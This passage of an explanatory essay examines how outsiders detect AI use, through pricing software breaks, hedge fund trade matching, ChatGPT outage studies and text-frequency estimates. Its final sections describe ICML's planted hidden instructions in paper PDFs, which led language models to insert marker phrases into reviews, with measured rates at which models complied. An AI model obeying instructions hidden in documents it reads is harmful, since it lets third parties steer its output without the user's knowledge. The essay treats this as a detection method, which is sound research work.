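Of 13,426 stations, 92% had a significant break in the number of price changes and 84% in their size. Of the 5,908 stations with a nearby rival, 92% had one in response time. After a break, the average number of price changes rose from 5 a day to 9, and the average response time fell from 80 minutes to 50. But breaks were so common that finding one does little to distinguish buyers of the software from other stations. Over three years, a station may get a new manager, new opening hours or new competitors, and any of these can permanently shift an average.

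The team therefore labeled a station an adopter only if at least two of its three markers broke within eight weeks of each other. This gave 4,441 adopters, about 30% of the stations in the final sample.

To estimate how many coincidences would occur by chance, suppose that each marker's break is equally likely to fall in any of the 109 weeks, independently of the other markers. Two breaks can then fall in 109 × 109 = 11,881 combinations of weeks, of which 1,781 are no more than eight weeks apart, so the chance of a coincidence is 15%. With three markers, the chance that at least one of the three pairs coincides is 40%. The table applies these probabilities to the stations for which each combination of markers could be tested.

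| Breaks within eight weeks | Stations tested | Expected by luck | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and size of changes | 13,426 | about 2,010 | 3,104 |
| Number of changes and response time | 5,908 | about 890 | 1,062 |
| Size of changes and response time | 5,908 | about 890 | 812 |
| All three | 5,908 | about 100 | 250 |

In total, about 3,500 stations would qualify as adopters by chance, compared with the 4,441 that the team found. Counting only significant breaks leaves some stations with fewer breaks that could coincide, which lowers the expected number to about 2,800, still more than half of the 4,441.

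The largest excess over chance is also the hardest to interpret, because a station that starts changing its price more often will usually change it by less each time, whoever is making the changes, so those two markers tend to break together. Size and response time are less closely connected, and they broke together slightly less often than expected by chance. The most impressive result is in the last row, where only 250 stations had all three breaks together, but that is two and a half times the number expected by chance.

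The better evidence is in the dates. More than half of the significant breaks in the number of price changes came in the spring and summer of 2017, which make up about a quarter of the candidate weeks. For each of the other two markers, more than a quarter of the breaks came in that summer alone, about an eighth of the weeks. Among the five largest brands, the average share of stations labeled as adopters was 5% at the end of 2016, 26% a year later and 34% at the end of 2018. Labels therefore accumulated about twice as fast per week in 2017 as in the second half of 2016. Luck has no reason to prefer 2017, and that was when the software arrived. (Clustering of this kind also makes coincidences more likely, but only slightly. It raises the 15% to about 17%.)

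So something changed across the industry in 2017, and software is a good explanation for it, but a much weaker one for the change at any one station. For example, some stations had breaks in both size and response time in mid-2016, and about 45% of these belonged to the brands Aral and Shell. Assad and colleagues suspect the cause was lingering effects of a price-matching policy that Shell had introduced in 2015.

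A station without the software might also look like an adopter because it keeps reacting to a rival that has it. The team replies that in most small markets with an adopter, the rival was not labeled as one. Of roughly 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations, about 700 had no adopter, 450 had one and 160 had two. This shows that having an adopter as a rival does not automatically get a station labeled as one. But if the labels had been assigned to stations at random, at the same overall rate, the figures would have been about 650, 540 and 110, which is not very different.

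Estimated profit margins rose by about 9% after adoption, but not at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. Random mislabeling should weaken such a pattern rather than create it, so the labels are unlikely to be purely random. However, the labels and the margins both come from the same prices, so a brand that told its managers to watch their rivals more closely might produce a similar pattern without buying any software.

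The method changed before publication. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team, describes the version that was about to appear in the *Journal of Political Economy*. That version dropped the size of price changes as a marker and added two others, the response to crude oil price shocks and the response to local weather. It counted a station as an adopter if its best-candidate breaks in at least two of the four markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of them adopted in the summer of 2017. The estimated effect on margins grew to about 15%, and to almost 40% in markets with two or three stations that all adopted. The published paper, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), keeps the main conclusion that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

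Shortening the window from eight weeks to four cuts the chance of a coincidence between a single pair of markers from 15% to 8%. But four markers make six pairs, so over the same 109 weeks, a station with a break in all four would still have a 41% chance of at least one coincidence. The team found only half that many adopters, so at least one of the assumptions behind the 41% must be wrong. Some stations may have lacked a usable break in one or more markers, or breaks in the response to weather may have fallen in different seasons from the other breaks. In any case, the drop from 30% to 20% came with a change in the definition, and neither figure is a measured rate of adoption.

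A correct label may well indicate delegation. Clark and Ershov report that the software's developers say a large majority of customers let the software set prices without human intervention. Outsiders could also look for breaks at a benefits office. In the invented example at the start, faster decisions, Sunday letters and repeated sentences all began in the same March. But outsiders would not have thousands of similar offices to compare, which would show how often such changes coincide anyway and whether many offices changed when a particular product came on the market.

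### Matching a fund to ChatGPT's output

The third method is to work out what an AI system would have recommended and then check whether the institution did it. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy and institutional clients. Large American investment companies must file their shareholdings every quarter. The sample covered 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to the third quarter of 2024.

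The team gave ChatGPT the transcripts of companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. For each company and quarter, ChatGPT answered 14 questions about what the company expected, such as whether revenue, wages or investment would rise. Each answer became a score from −1 (a fall) to 1 (a rise).

Then, separately for each fund and quarter, the team fitted two equations across the stocks in which the fund's holdings could change:

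ΔHⱼ = γ₀ + γ₁X₁ⱼ + … + γ₅X₅ⱼ + εⱼ

ΔHⱼ = γ₀ + γ₁X₁ⱼ + … + γ₅X₅ⱼ + β₁S₁ⱼ + … + β₁₄S₁₄ⱼ + εⱼ

ΔHⱼ is the percentage change in the fund's holding of stock j. The five X variables, which any investor could use, are the company's market value, book value relative to market value, return on assets, recent stock return and change in analysts' recommendations. The S variables are the 14 ChatGPT scores. All of them date from the end of the previous quarter, so the fund could have known them before it traded.

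R-squared is the share of the variation in ΔHⱼ that an equation explains. The team subtracts the first equation's R-squared from the second's and calls the difference the fund's reliance on generative AI. If ChatGPT's answers explain a good deal of the fund's trading that ordinary financial data do not, someone at the fund may have been using ChatGPT.

#### Why a high score may mean nothing

The trouble is that R-squared can't fall when an equation gets more variables. Even random numbers will fit some of the accidents in the data, and they fit more of them when there are few stocks. If the first equation has an R-squared of R₁² across n stocks, then adding 14 variables of pure noise raises it on average by

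(1 − R₁²) × 14 / (n − 6)

where 6 is the number of coefficients in the first equation. The second column of this table shows the result when the financial variables explain 10% of a fund's trading.

| Stocks in the regression | Average gain from 14 noise variables | Gain needed to pass the F-test at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

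The average reliance in the study was 0.260, which is about what noise would produce for a fund with 55 stocks. In the median case, the 14 ChatGPT scores added 2.2 times as much R-squared as the five financial variables did alone. If all 19 variables were noise, that ratio would be roughly three. Among funds that answered the team's later survey, reliance was lower at larger funds, which noise would also produce if larger funds hold more stocks.

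Goyal (2025), in the conference slides *Generative AI and Asset Management* discussing the paper, made the basic objection that because the gain is always positive, every fund would seem to have used ChatGPT in every quarter, including the years before it existed. Goyal also took the average gain to be 0.26%, which seemed small. The later version of the paper reports it as 0.260, or 26 percentage points, so the concern should be how large it is.

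Sheng and colleagues deal with this by using a partial F-test to decide which funds count as adopters:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 14] / [RSS₂ / (n − 20)]

RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the variation that the first and second equations leave unexplained, and 20 is the number of coefficients in the second. The numerator is the improvement per added variable. The denominator is roughly the improvement that a useless variable would bring. If a fund holds 60 stocks and its R-squared rises from 0.10 to 0.33, its F-statistic is about 1, which is what noise would give. The fund would need an F-statistic of about 2.6 to count as an adopter at the 1% level. A fund with 500 stocks and the same rise would pass easily.

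The evidence for AI use therefore comes from the F-test, not the reliance score. The test also seems to work properly, since its average p-value was close to the 0.5 expected from pure noise before 2022 and then fell to about 0.3 by early 2023. Goyal suggested using the test's yes-or-no result as the main measure. The paper does this for its adoption estimates and in one check on early adopters, but it still uses the score for its main performance finding, that reliance on AI was associated with 2% to 4% higher annual returns after ChatGPT's release.

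#### From 3% to 2%, and from 23% to 21%

Nobody could have used ChatGPT before 2021, so the funds that the test flagged in those years show how often it is wrong. It flagged about 3% of them. A test at the 1% level should flag 1% by luck alone. Sheng and colleagues subtract this and put the remaining 2% down to funds whose trading happened to resemble ChatGPT's answers. They call the 2% their false-positive rate. In the sense used here, the rate is 3%, because a fund flagged by luck is just as wrongly flagged as one flagged for a resemblance. (They add that a few of these funds may really have had generative AI of their own, in which case the true rate would be lower.)

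At the end of 2022, the test flagged 23% of funds. Subtracting the 2% gives the paper's estimate that 21% had adopted generative AI. This correction is rough because the 2% applies only to funds that had not adopted it. The estimate rises to over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024.

All this assumes that the error rate stayed at its pre-2021 level. The team argues that if the test were only picking up funds with similar information, there would be no reason for a jump when ChatGPT appeared. That argument is good but not conclusive. The 14 questions cover wages, the cost of supplies and the prices that companies charge, and high inflation in 2022 gave many investors who had never used ChatGPT new reasons to trade on those subjects. Inflation would explain a jump in 2022 better than it explains the continued rise through 2024.

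Goyal also raised a puzzle about the earlier years. ChatGPT is good at predicting companies' plans and returns from transcripts, and so are some hedge funds. The funds' trades in 2017 should therefore have matched ChatGPT's answers, even though the funds could not have used it then, but the match was close to zero. Goyal reasoned that either ChatGPT or the funds must have been bad at these predictions before 2022. The false-positive rate is so low because of this missing match, and until someone explains it, nobody can be sure that it would have lasted.

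Goyal also objected that the test ignores direction, so a fund that always did the opposite of what ChatGPT's answers implied would count as a heavy user. A later version of the paper separates trades that agree with ChatGPT from trades that disagree, and finds that the trades that agree earned more. But it works out what ChatGPT "recommends" from the equation fitted to the fund's own trades, so a fund that consistently did the opposite would still appear to agree. Goyal also asked why some funds seem to use ChatGPT in one quarter and stop in the next. The team found that flagged funds are more likely than others to be flagged again over the following year. That is reassuring, though a fund whose lasting investment style happened to resemble ChatGPT's answers would also be flagged repeatedly.

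#### Asking the funds

In 2025 the team had a market research firm ask 45 hedge funds, 33 of them from the study's sample, whether and when they had begun using generative AI for investment. Few others in this field have managed to ask institutions directly.

| | Estimate from holdings | Survey of the 33 funds |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 2% | 6% |
| End of 2022 | 21% | 21% |
| 2023 | over 40% | 33% |
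| 2024 | close to 60% | 63% |

The agreement is close, but partly due to luck. The survey's 21% is seven of 33 funds, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 38%. The survey still makes it much less likely that the whole rise is an artifact of inflation or the statistics.

It gives much less support for judging a single fund. Surveyed funds' reliance scores were higher on average after the funds said they had adopted AI, and the difference was statistically significant. But the difference was only 0.034, while scores typically varied by 0.218. If the scores follow a bell curve, picking the higher of two scores, one from a user and one from a non-user, would identify the user only about 55% of the time. The F-test may well do better, but the published comparison uses the score. Counting how many funds the F-test flagged among those that reported using AI, and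 how many among the others, would give its sensitivity and false-positive rate based on something close to ground truth.

The team also looked for weaker results in quarters with many ChatGPT outages, and found only weak evidence of them.

Hedge funds' public descriptions of their strategies suggest much lower adoption. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarizes a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, who classified funds by those descriptions. Only about 2.7% of the funds in their sample were AI-driven in 2023, when Sheng and colleagues put adoption at over 40%. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Chen, Sialm and Xu counted a fund only if it described using AI techniques to make predictions and generate trading signals, while Sheng and colleagues' survey might count a fund whose analyst asks ChatGPT to summarize a transcript.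 An outsider would therefore have no grounds to accuse a fund of hiding its AI use just because it counted as an adopter in the survey but not as AI-driven in the study.

### Matching a fund to a neural network

Machine learning was in use on Wall Street long before ChatGPT. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, built a measure of it for American mutual funds, which are open to ordinary savers. They trained a neural network to predict each stock's return over the next quarter from public information, including financial data, company filings, earnings calls and hundreds of millions of news articles. Each quarter they ranked the stocks by predicted return and gave them scores from −5 for the worst tenth to +5 for the best. A fund's measure is then

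Σ (fund's weight in the stock − benchmark's weight in the stock) × score

where the benchmark is whichever of 21 market indexes the fund most resembles. Suppose a fund puts 4% of its money into a stock with a score of +5, and the stock makes up 1% of the index. That adds 0.03 × 5 = 0.15. If the fund also avoids a stock that makes up 2% of the index and has a score of −5, that adds another 0.10.

Unlike the hedge fund test, this measure accounts for direction, so a fund that does the opposite of what the network suggests gets a negative value. It also doesn't rise automatically with the number of variables, because it doesn't involve fitting an equation to each fund. However, it is a matter of degree, with no cutoff above which a fund counts as a user of machine learning, so there is no false-positive rate to estimate.

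Hu and colleagues checked the measure against two outside sources. The 46 funds they found that describe themselves as using AI scored 0.68 higher than other funds with the same investment style, a difference of about one standard deviation. They also examined employees' online profiles and found that fund companies with more staff skilled in AI tended to have higher-scoring funds. The first check is a clearer success than anything in the hedge fund study, but the two groups still overlap a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in six ordinary funds would score above the average AI fund.

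Some of those ordinary funds are probably just good at picking stocks. The network is trained to predict returns, so a manager who predicts returns well by other means will own many of the same shares. Hu and colleagues interpret a rising trend over two decades as growing adoption, but some funds already matched the network closely in the early 2000s, when no fund could have been running a model like it on so much text. This suggests that skilled managers often match the network without using one. The funds with the highest values also trade less than those with the lowest, although following the network's changing predictions exactly would require constant trading. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that skilled managers combine machine learning with their own judgment, but the pattern would look the same if many of them were patient investors who used no machine learning.

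Both ways of matching funds to a model require the outsider to have roughly the same information as the fund. This is realistic for shares because earnings calls and company filings are public, but an insurer decides claims from medical records and repair estimates that only it and the claimant see. A researcher could give published benefit decisions to an AI model the office is likely to use and check whether the model reaches the same outcomes. However, a decision letter includes only the facts the office selected, usually after it had made the decision.

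## The view that behavior reveals only how common AI use is

Sheng and colleagues compared hedge funds' trades with ChatGPT's answers. Their estimate of how many funds used AI came close to a survey's, but a fund's individual score was almost no help in judging whether that fund used it. On the more cautious view, outsiders can usually learn how much a population relies on AI, but not which of its members do. Researchers whose work fits this view measure whole markets or large collections of documents without trying to identify users, sometimes only because they have no data on individuals.

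Their best tool is the outage test. A skilled manager whose trades happen to resemble ChatGPT's answers will keep making them while ChatGPT is down, so if an outage causes trading to change, somebody was relying on the service.

### How the test works

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, used the test on American retail investors, private individuals who trade for themselves. The paper starts with unplanned outages. OpenAI's public incident reports list 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours, lasting 101 minutes on average. An outage would be misleading if a market crash had caused it by sending too many investors to ChatGPT, because the crash would also change their trading. The reports give a cause for 11 of the 21 outages, such as an unstable database or a power failure at a data center, and none of these causes has a plausible connection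 with share prices.

The study by He compares each stock in each five-minute interval of an outage with the same stock at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. On March 20, 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 p.m. and stayed down until after the market closed at 4 p.m. The study compares that period with the same hours on March 13, 14, 16 and 17. It leaves out March 15 because ChatGPT had another outage that day.

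An equation then separates the outage from ordinary differences between stocks and times of day:

Yᵢₜₚ = αᵢ + δₑₚ + βOutageₜₚ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜₚ

Y is the amount of retail trading in stock i on day t in interval p. Outage is 1 while ChatGPT is down and 0 otherwise, and X stands for controls such as recent returns and volatility. The fixed effects αᵢ and δₑₚ are separate constants for each stock and for each time slot around each outage e. αᵢ accounts for people always trading some stocks more than others, and δₑₚ accounts for trading being quieter at lunchtime than in the last half hour of the day. The coefficient β is the remaining difference in trading between outage and comparison periods.

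The last step is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis for a time when the service was working. In He's study, the placebo is the day before each outage. A similar fall on that day would suggest that the design produces falls even without an outage.

Market data do not identify retail investors, so the study uses trade prices as a proxy. Brokers often fill retail investors' orders away from the exchanges, at prices a fraction of a cent better than the best public price. A trade priced slightly off a whole cent therefore probably came from a retail investor.

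### What happened when ChatGPT failed

Retail trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages and the number of trades by 6.3%. The sample has more than 1.5 million observations from 2,340 stocks, but only 21 outages. Anything else that happened in the market on those days affected all the stocks at once. The reported standard errors allow for this and imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1% to 10% for the fall in volume and 1% to 11% for the fall in the number of trades.

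The results barely changed without company news days, or without four outages that coincided with major economic announcements. The placebo test found no statistically significant fall, but its t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) were −1.34 for volume and −1.64 for the number of trades, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages. Trading was therefore also somewhat low on the day before, which makes the placebo test less reassuring than an insignificant result would usually be.

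More strangely, the part of volatility shared by the whole market fell by 27.5% during outages. His explanation is that ChatGPT normally leads investors to trade alike. But a 6% loss of retail trades seems too small to calm the whole market that much. Perhaps some outages fell on calmer days than the ones before them, and people also trade less on calm days. The March 20 outage, which accounts for almost a tenth of the outage time, may be an example. Silicon Valley Bank had failed on March 10, so the comparison days came from a week of turmoil. The placebo day, March 17, was in the same week, so it could not reveal the problem. The controls for volatility should remove some of the distortion, but probably not all of it.

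The first major study of this kind avoids part of this difficulty by comparing stocks with one another. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, examined total trading volume, including trades by institutions, during eight outages between February and August 2023. They also checked news reports for other services that failed at the same times. Volume fell significantly, though two accounts from their university give different figures: roughly 10% in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for those with more shares held by institutions that trade in and out quickly. A quiet afternoon would also reduce trading generally, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce it most for companies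 with fresh news.

The timing also suggests what people were using ChatGPT for. Chong reports that volume dropped markedly only about 30 minutes into an outage. If programs had been sending ChatGPT's choices straight to the exchange, trading should have fallen at once. The delay makes more sense if investors were using ChatGPT to digest information before they traded.

Outages can also strengthen the evidence from matching trades to an AI's output. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), retail trades began to follow a signal called AI sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and followed it less closely during ChatGPT outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had already followed the signal before ChatGPT existed. The researchers infer that short sellers had machine learning years earlier, although skill could also explain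 why their trades matched the signal. Skill is a much poorer explanation for the retail trades, because it doesn't account for the weaker match during outages.

None of this identifies a trader. In an earlier version of their paper, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (2024), Cheng, Lin and Zhao used the size of the fall to score AI-assisted trading in each company's shares. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses outages to measure each company's exposure to ChatGPT. A high score means that some of the people trading a company's shares probably use ChatGPT, but it doesn't show which ones.

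### New programs stop, but old ones keep trading

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, moved the test to Ethereum, a blockchain whose public ledger records both trades and the release of new trading programs. Wu combined the AIDA registry, which lists 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI and related services in 2025 and 2026, with the records of about 9,000 Ethereum addresses. An address is an account identified by a cryptographic key instead of a name. The owners of these addresses run programs that, for example, buy a token in one place and sell it for more in another within a single transaction.

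On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level, with a confidence interval of 49% to 92%, and it was 66% two days later. The number releasing contracts of any kind, most of them unrelated to trading, stayed close to normal at 94%. Programs already running kept trading, with arbitrage at 99% of its usual rate during outages. People were therefore probably using AI to write the programs, which then traded without it, so someone who looked only at the trades would have missed the use of AI.

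Wu's data also contain what may be a false alarm. When a loan on the blockchain no longer has enough collateral, anyone can repay part of it and take some of the collateral at a discount. During outages, these liquidations ran at 25% of their level on nearby days, which looks as if many AI-run programs had stopped. The next table uses only the 29 outages with suitable comparison days for every period.

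| Period | Liquidations, compared with nearby days |
|---|---|
| 6 to 3 hours before the outage | 22% |
| 3 to 1 hours before | 111% |
| Last hour before | 21% |
| During the outage | 75% |
| Equal period afterwards | 114% |

The deepest falls came while the AI services were still working. Liquidations happen in bursts when prices drop, so a few quiet hours can look like a dramatic drop in activity. But when Wu compared outages with the same weekday in earlier weeks, the outage period stood out, and the paper does not explain the shortfall. Without the earlier periods for comparison, the first figure would have looked like strong evidence that AI was running the programs.

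### What a 6% fall says about users

It is tempting to read a 6% fall as meaning that 6% of investors depend on ChatGPT. But some users switch to another AI system during an outage and others trade anyway. If users normally account for a share s of trading, and a fraction d of their trading stops, the total falls by s × d. Many combinations give 6%:

| Users' normal share of trading | Part of their trading that stops |
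|---|---|
| 6% | All of it |
| 12% | Half |
| 24% | A quarter |
| 48% | An eighth |

The last row may be closest to the truth. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that nearly half already used generative AI. If these users did nearly half of the trading, about seven-eighths of their trading continued without ChatGPT.

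Users' share of investors could also be far below 6%, because the test measures trading rather than people. If users trade ten times as much as everyone else and stop completely during an outage, they need to be only about 0.6% of investors to cause a 6% fall. An investor who delays a trade by two hours because of the outage also contributes to the fall, even though the trade still happens.

Outages at stockbrokers are easier to interpret than ChatGPT outages because researchers know whose customers have lost access. Eaton, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality*, found that markets became more liquid and less volatile when outages stopped customers of the trading app Robinhood from trading, and less liquid and more volatile when traditional retail brokers had outages. During a ChatGPT outage, everyone can still trade, and outsiders do not know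 who has lost a tool.

Switching should also make the test less sensitive as more people use several AI systems. Lee quotes Cheng as saying that big financial institutions already do. One answer is to look for times when several services fail together. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic on how share prices react to news. The paper covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025, and separates severe failures at one provider from failures at several. Nobody can switch to a service that is also down, so comparing the two kinds of failure could show how much of an outage's effect switching hides.

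### Counting AI-written documents

Researchers who study text have a similar problem and have made the difference between a share and a user unusually clear. Programs that try to detect AI writing in a single document are unreliable, so *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates the AI share of a whole collection without classifying any document in it. The method starts with texts that people are known to have written and has a language model produce comparable ones. Word frequencies in the two sets give P(x), the probability of a text x if a person wrote it, and Q(x), its probability if AI did. If a fraction α of the collection is AI-written, the probability of finding text x in it is

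(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)

The estimate is the α that makes the actual collection most probable.

An invented example shows how the share of AI-written releases can be estimated even when individual ones can't be reliably detected. Suppose "underscores" appears in 2% of human-written press releases and 10% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 400 of 10,000 releases, or 4%, then AI wrote about 25% of them, because 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. The sampling error is only about five percentage points either way. But the word is a poor guide to who wrote a particular release, since people wrote 150 of the 400 that contain it, and 2,250 of the 2,500 AI-written releases don't contain it. Using many words reduces both kinds of mistake, but the share is still much easier to estimate than the authorship of one release.

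*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) applied this approach to corporate and United Nations press releases, consumer complaints and job advertisements. The human examples were texts written before ChatGPT's release. On test collections with a known AI share, the error was always below 3.3%. Real collections may be harder to measure, because writers use different AI models and edit the output.

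Researchers have also estimated AI use in documents that feed directly into decisions. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), which runs an AI-text detector on government documents from two political systems, cites an earlier estimate for peer reviews at AI conferences. Soon after ChatGPT's release, AI had probably written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text. A conference chair could learn from this that the problem was real, but not which reviewers had let AI judge a paper and which had only used it to improve their English.

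*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) studied institutions that do have names, the offices of members of the US Congress. It counted long dashes without spaces around them in members' press releases. ChatGPT is known for these dashes, and the usual press style forbids them. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13% to 24.8% in 2025, after four stable years. Of the 262 offices with enough releases from both periods, 75.6% used the dash more often than before.

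That is about 198 offices, but they can't all be assumed to have taken up AI, because dash use would also change a little from year to year in offices that never used AI. Suppose that dash use rose by chance in half of the offices without AI, and rose in every office that took it up. Then about 134 of the 198 took up AI and 64 did not. The typical change was also tiny, about one extra dash in every 28,000 characters. The paper calls the dash a population-level indicator and not a way to detect who wrote a release.

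### The case for testing one institution at a time

Those who think outsiders can identify single institutions can reasonably reply that much of this caution comes from the data. The study lists the lack of account-level trades as a limitation of its own, not of outage tests in general. The fall in trading was small because the test mixed ChatGPT's users with everyone else. A single institution that handed all its decisions to one AI service would stop making them during an outage, rather than slow down by 6%.

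The benefits office that makes 4,000 decisions in a working week averages about 100 an hour. If it issued none during a four-hour outage at its AI supplier and then returned to normal, the pattern would be striking even without statistical analysis, especially if it recurred in the next outage. Some Ethereum traders also trade often enough to be tested individually. The fifty most active addresses in Wu's data averaged about 90 trades a day each for more than two years.

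Some evidence also comes from individuals. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, which worked much like a long outage in one country. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that the ban did more harm to the work of financial analysts whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted. Two separate traces, the style of the reports and the reaction to the ban, therefore pointed to some of the same people. But the study compared groups, and any one analyst's work may have got worse that month for other reasons.

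Having many decisions also helps only if AI affects them. Wu's busy addresses made thousands of trades, but their trading did not change in response to outages. Their releases of new programs did change, but there were only 2,892 releases across nearly 9,000 addresses in two years, far too few to test most addresses separately.

A benefits office might be easier to test, or it might show nothing. Its letters probably carry a date but no time, so a two-hour outage would not show in the day's total. Software could hold finished letters in a queue and release them at a steady rate, or switch to a second supplier within seconds. If the office runs an AI model on its own computers, outages of public AI services will not affect it.

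## The view that outsiders must plant a test

On this view, watching an institution's ordinary behavior is too weak a method, because a person using AI may reach the same decisions at the same pace as a person without it. An outsider could instead send material that an AI and a person would handle differently, and look for the difference in the reply. This could work even if public outages don't affect the AI model, because the model still has to read what people send in.

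The best evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers. In 2026, the organizers of one large conference used a planted signal to identify individual reviewers. They were enforcing their own rule and did not propose the method for insurers or welfare agencies.

### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026. Its main-track reviewers worked under one of two policies, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The conservative policy banned language models from every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organizers' account, reports that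 every reviewer under the conservative policy had chosen it or said they would accept either one.

The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. For each paper, they drew two at random and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. A language model would read the instruction, but a person would not normally see it. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would usually submit the two phrases. The organizers then searched each review for its paper's pair. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

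The search flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Of those reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who had to review papers because they had submitted their own. The organizers rejected the 497 papers tied to these 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted the flagged reviews and expelled the 51 reviewers who had flags on more than half of their reviews. They later calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban was one in 10,000.

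An experiment at the same conference suggests that studying the reviewers' scores would not have worked. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some willing reviewers to each policy and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified 48% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy, so the policy changed how people worked. But the average scores differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 200 characters longer, which would not help anyone identify a particular reviewer. However, the permissive policy did not let AI judge the paper, and reviews that AI wrote from scratch might have differed more.

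### Why the error rate is known in advance

ICML's method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its advantage is that testers can cap the false-positive rate without assuming anything about how people write.

Suppose there are W possible phrases, and a review written by a person happens to contain k of them. The testers drew their phrase at random, so the draw has no connection with the reviewer's style or vocabulary. The chance that the drawn phrase is one of those k is therefore

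k / W

A reviewer with unusual habits may use more of the dictionary's phrases than other people, but the testers can count them. Requiring two phrases makes a coincidence far less likely. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14 billion possible pairs. A review that used eight of the phrases would contain 28 pairs, so it would match the pair planted in its paper about once in 500 million draws. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under ICML's ban used eight phrases, the chance of even one false match would be about 0.0001, the same as the organizers' figure.

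A detector based on writing style offers no such guarantee. Its designers measure how often people showed some feature in the past and assume that the rate still holds. Rao and colleagues give three reasons to distrust this approach. The rate is an average, so someone who naturally writes that way will face an accusation every time. Writing habits also change, partly because people now read so much AI text. And even a low error rate produces many wrong accusations across tens of thousands of reviews. The hedge fund test had a similar weakness, since its false-positive rate came from trades made before 2021. The organizers of NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, also had to rely on other people's writing when they ran Pangram on a set of submitted papers. NeurIPS's *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (2026) cites audits that put the detector's false-positive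 rate below 0.1%, and uses papers from before ChatGPT as a control.

Choosing markers at random lets testers calculate the error rate, but doesn't guarantee that the rate is low. Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of marker and checked how often each occurred by accident in 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT existed. The fourth column below, calculated by multiplying their figures, shows how many wrong flags to expect if testers had planted one marker per review and flagged every match.

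| Marker | Possible versions | Versions in an average human review | Expected wrong flags in 10,022 reviews | AI-written reviews that included the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 95–100% |
| Set opening phrase | 1,200 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 80–96% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 4.564 | 46 | 45–95% |

The technical terms do badly because reviewers use such terms all the time and there are only 1,000 to draw from. The invented citation, a random surname and year, does best on both measures. The ranges in the last column are for different models, with the instruction hidden in the simplest way. The average for the citation was 98.6%. When a second model reworded the review, the citation survived at least 94% of the time. It also appeared in 89% of the reviews GPT-4o wrote of 52 grant proposals, which are closer to the files a public agency handles.

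Rao and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the check on newer models shortly before ICML's deadline and found success rates above 80% for most of them. Developers have good reason to lower that rate, because criminals also use hidden instructions. A model that ignores hidden instructions would make the test less sensitive but would not cause wrong accusations.

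The calculation rules out only coincidence. It no longer applies once a reviewer has seen the hidden text, because the review may depend on the draw. This is why ICML needed people to check the matches.

### What the test missed

ICML flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. In a later anonymous survey that excluded everyone already caught, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban told Kim and colleagues that they had used a language model.

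The first percentage counts reviews and the second counts reviewers, so they can only be compared roughly. Main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each, so about 10,000 people worked under the ban. The test caught 506 of them, or about 5%. If 22.5% of the rest also used a model, the test caught about one in five of those who broke the rule. The true share could be quite different, because only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey and some of them may not have admitted using a model.

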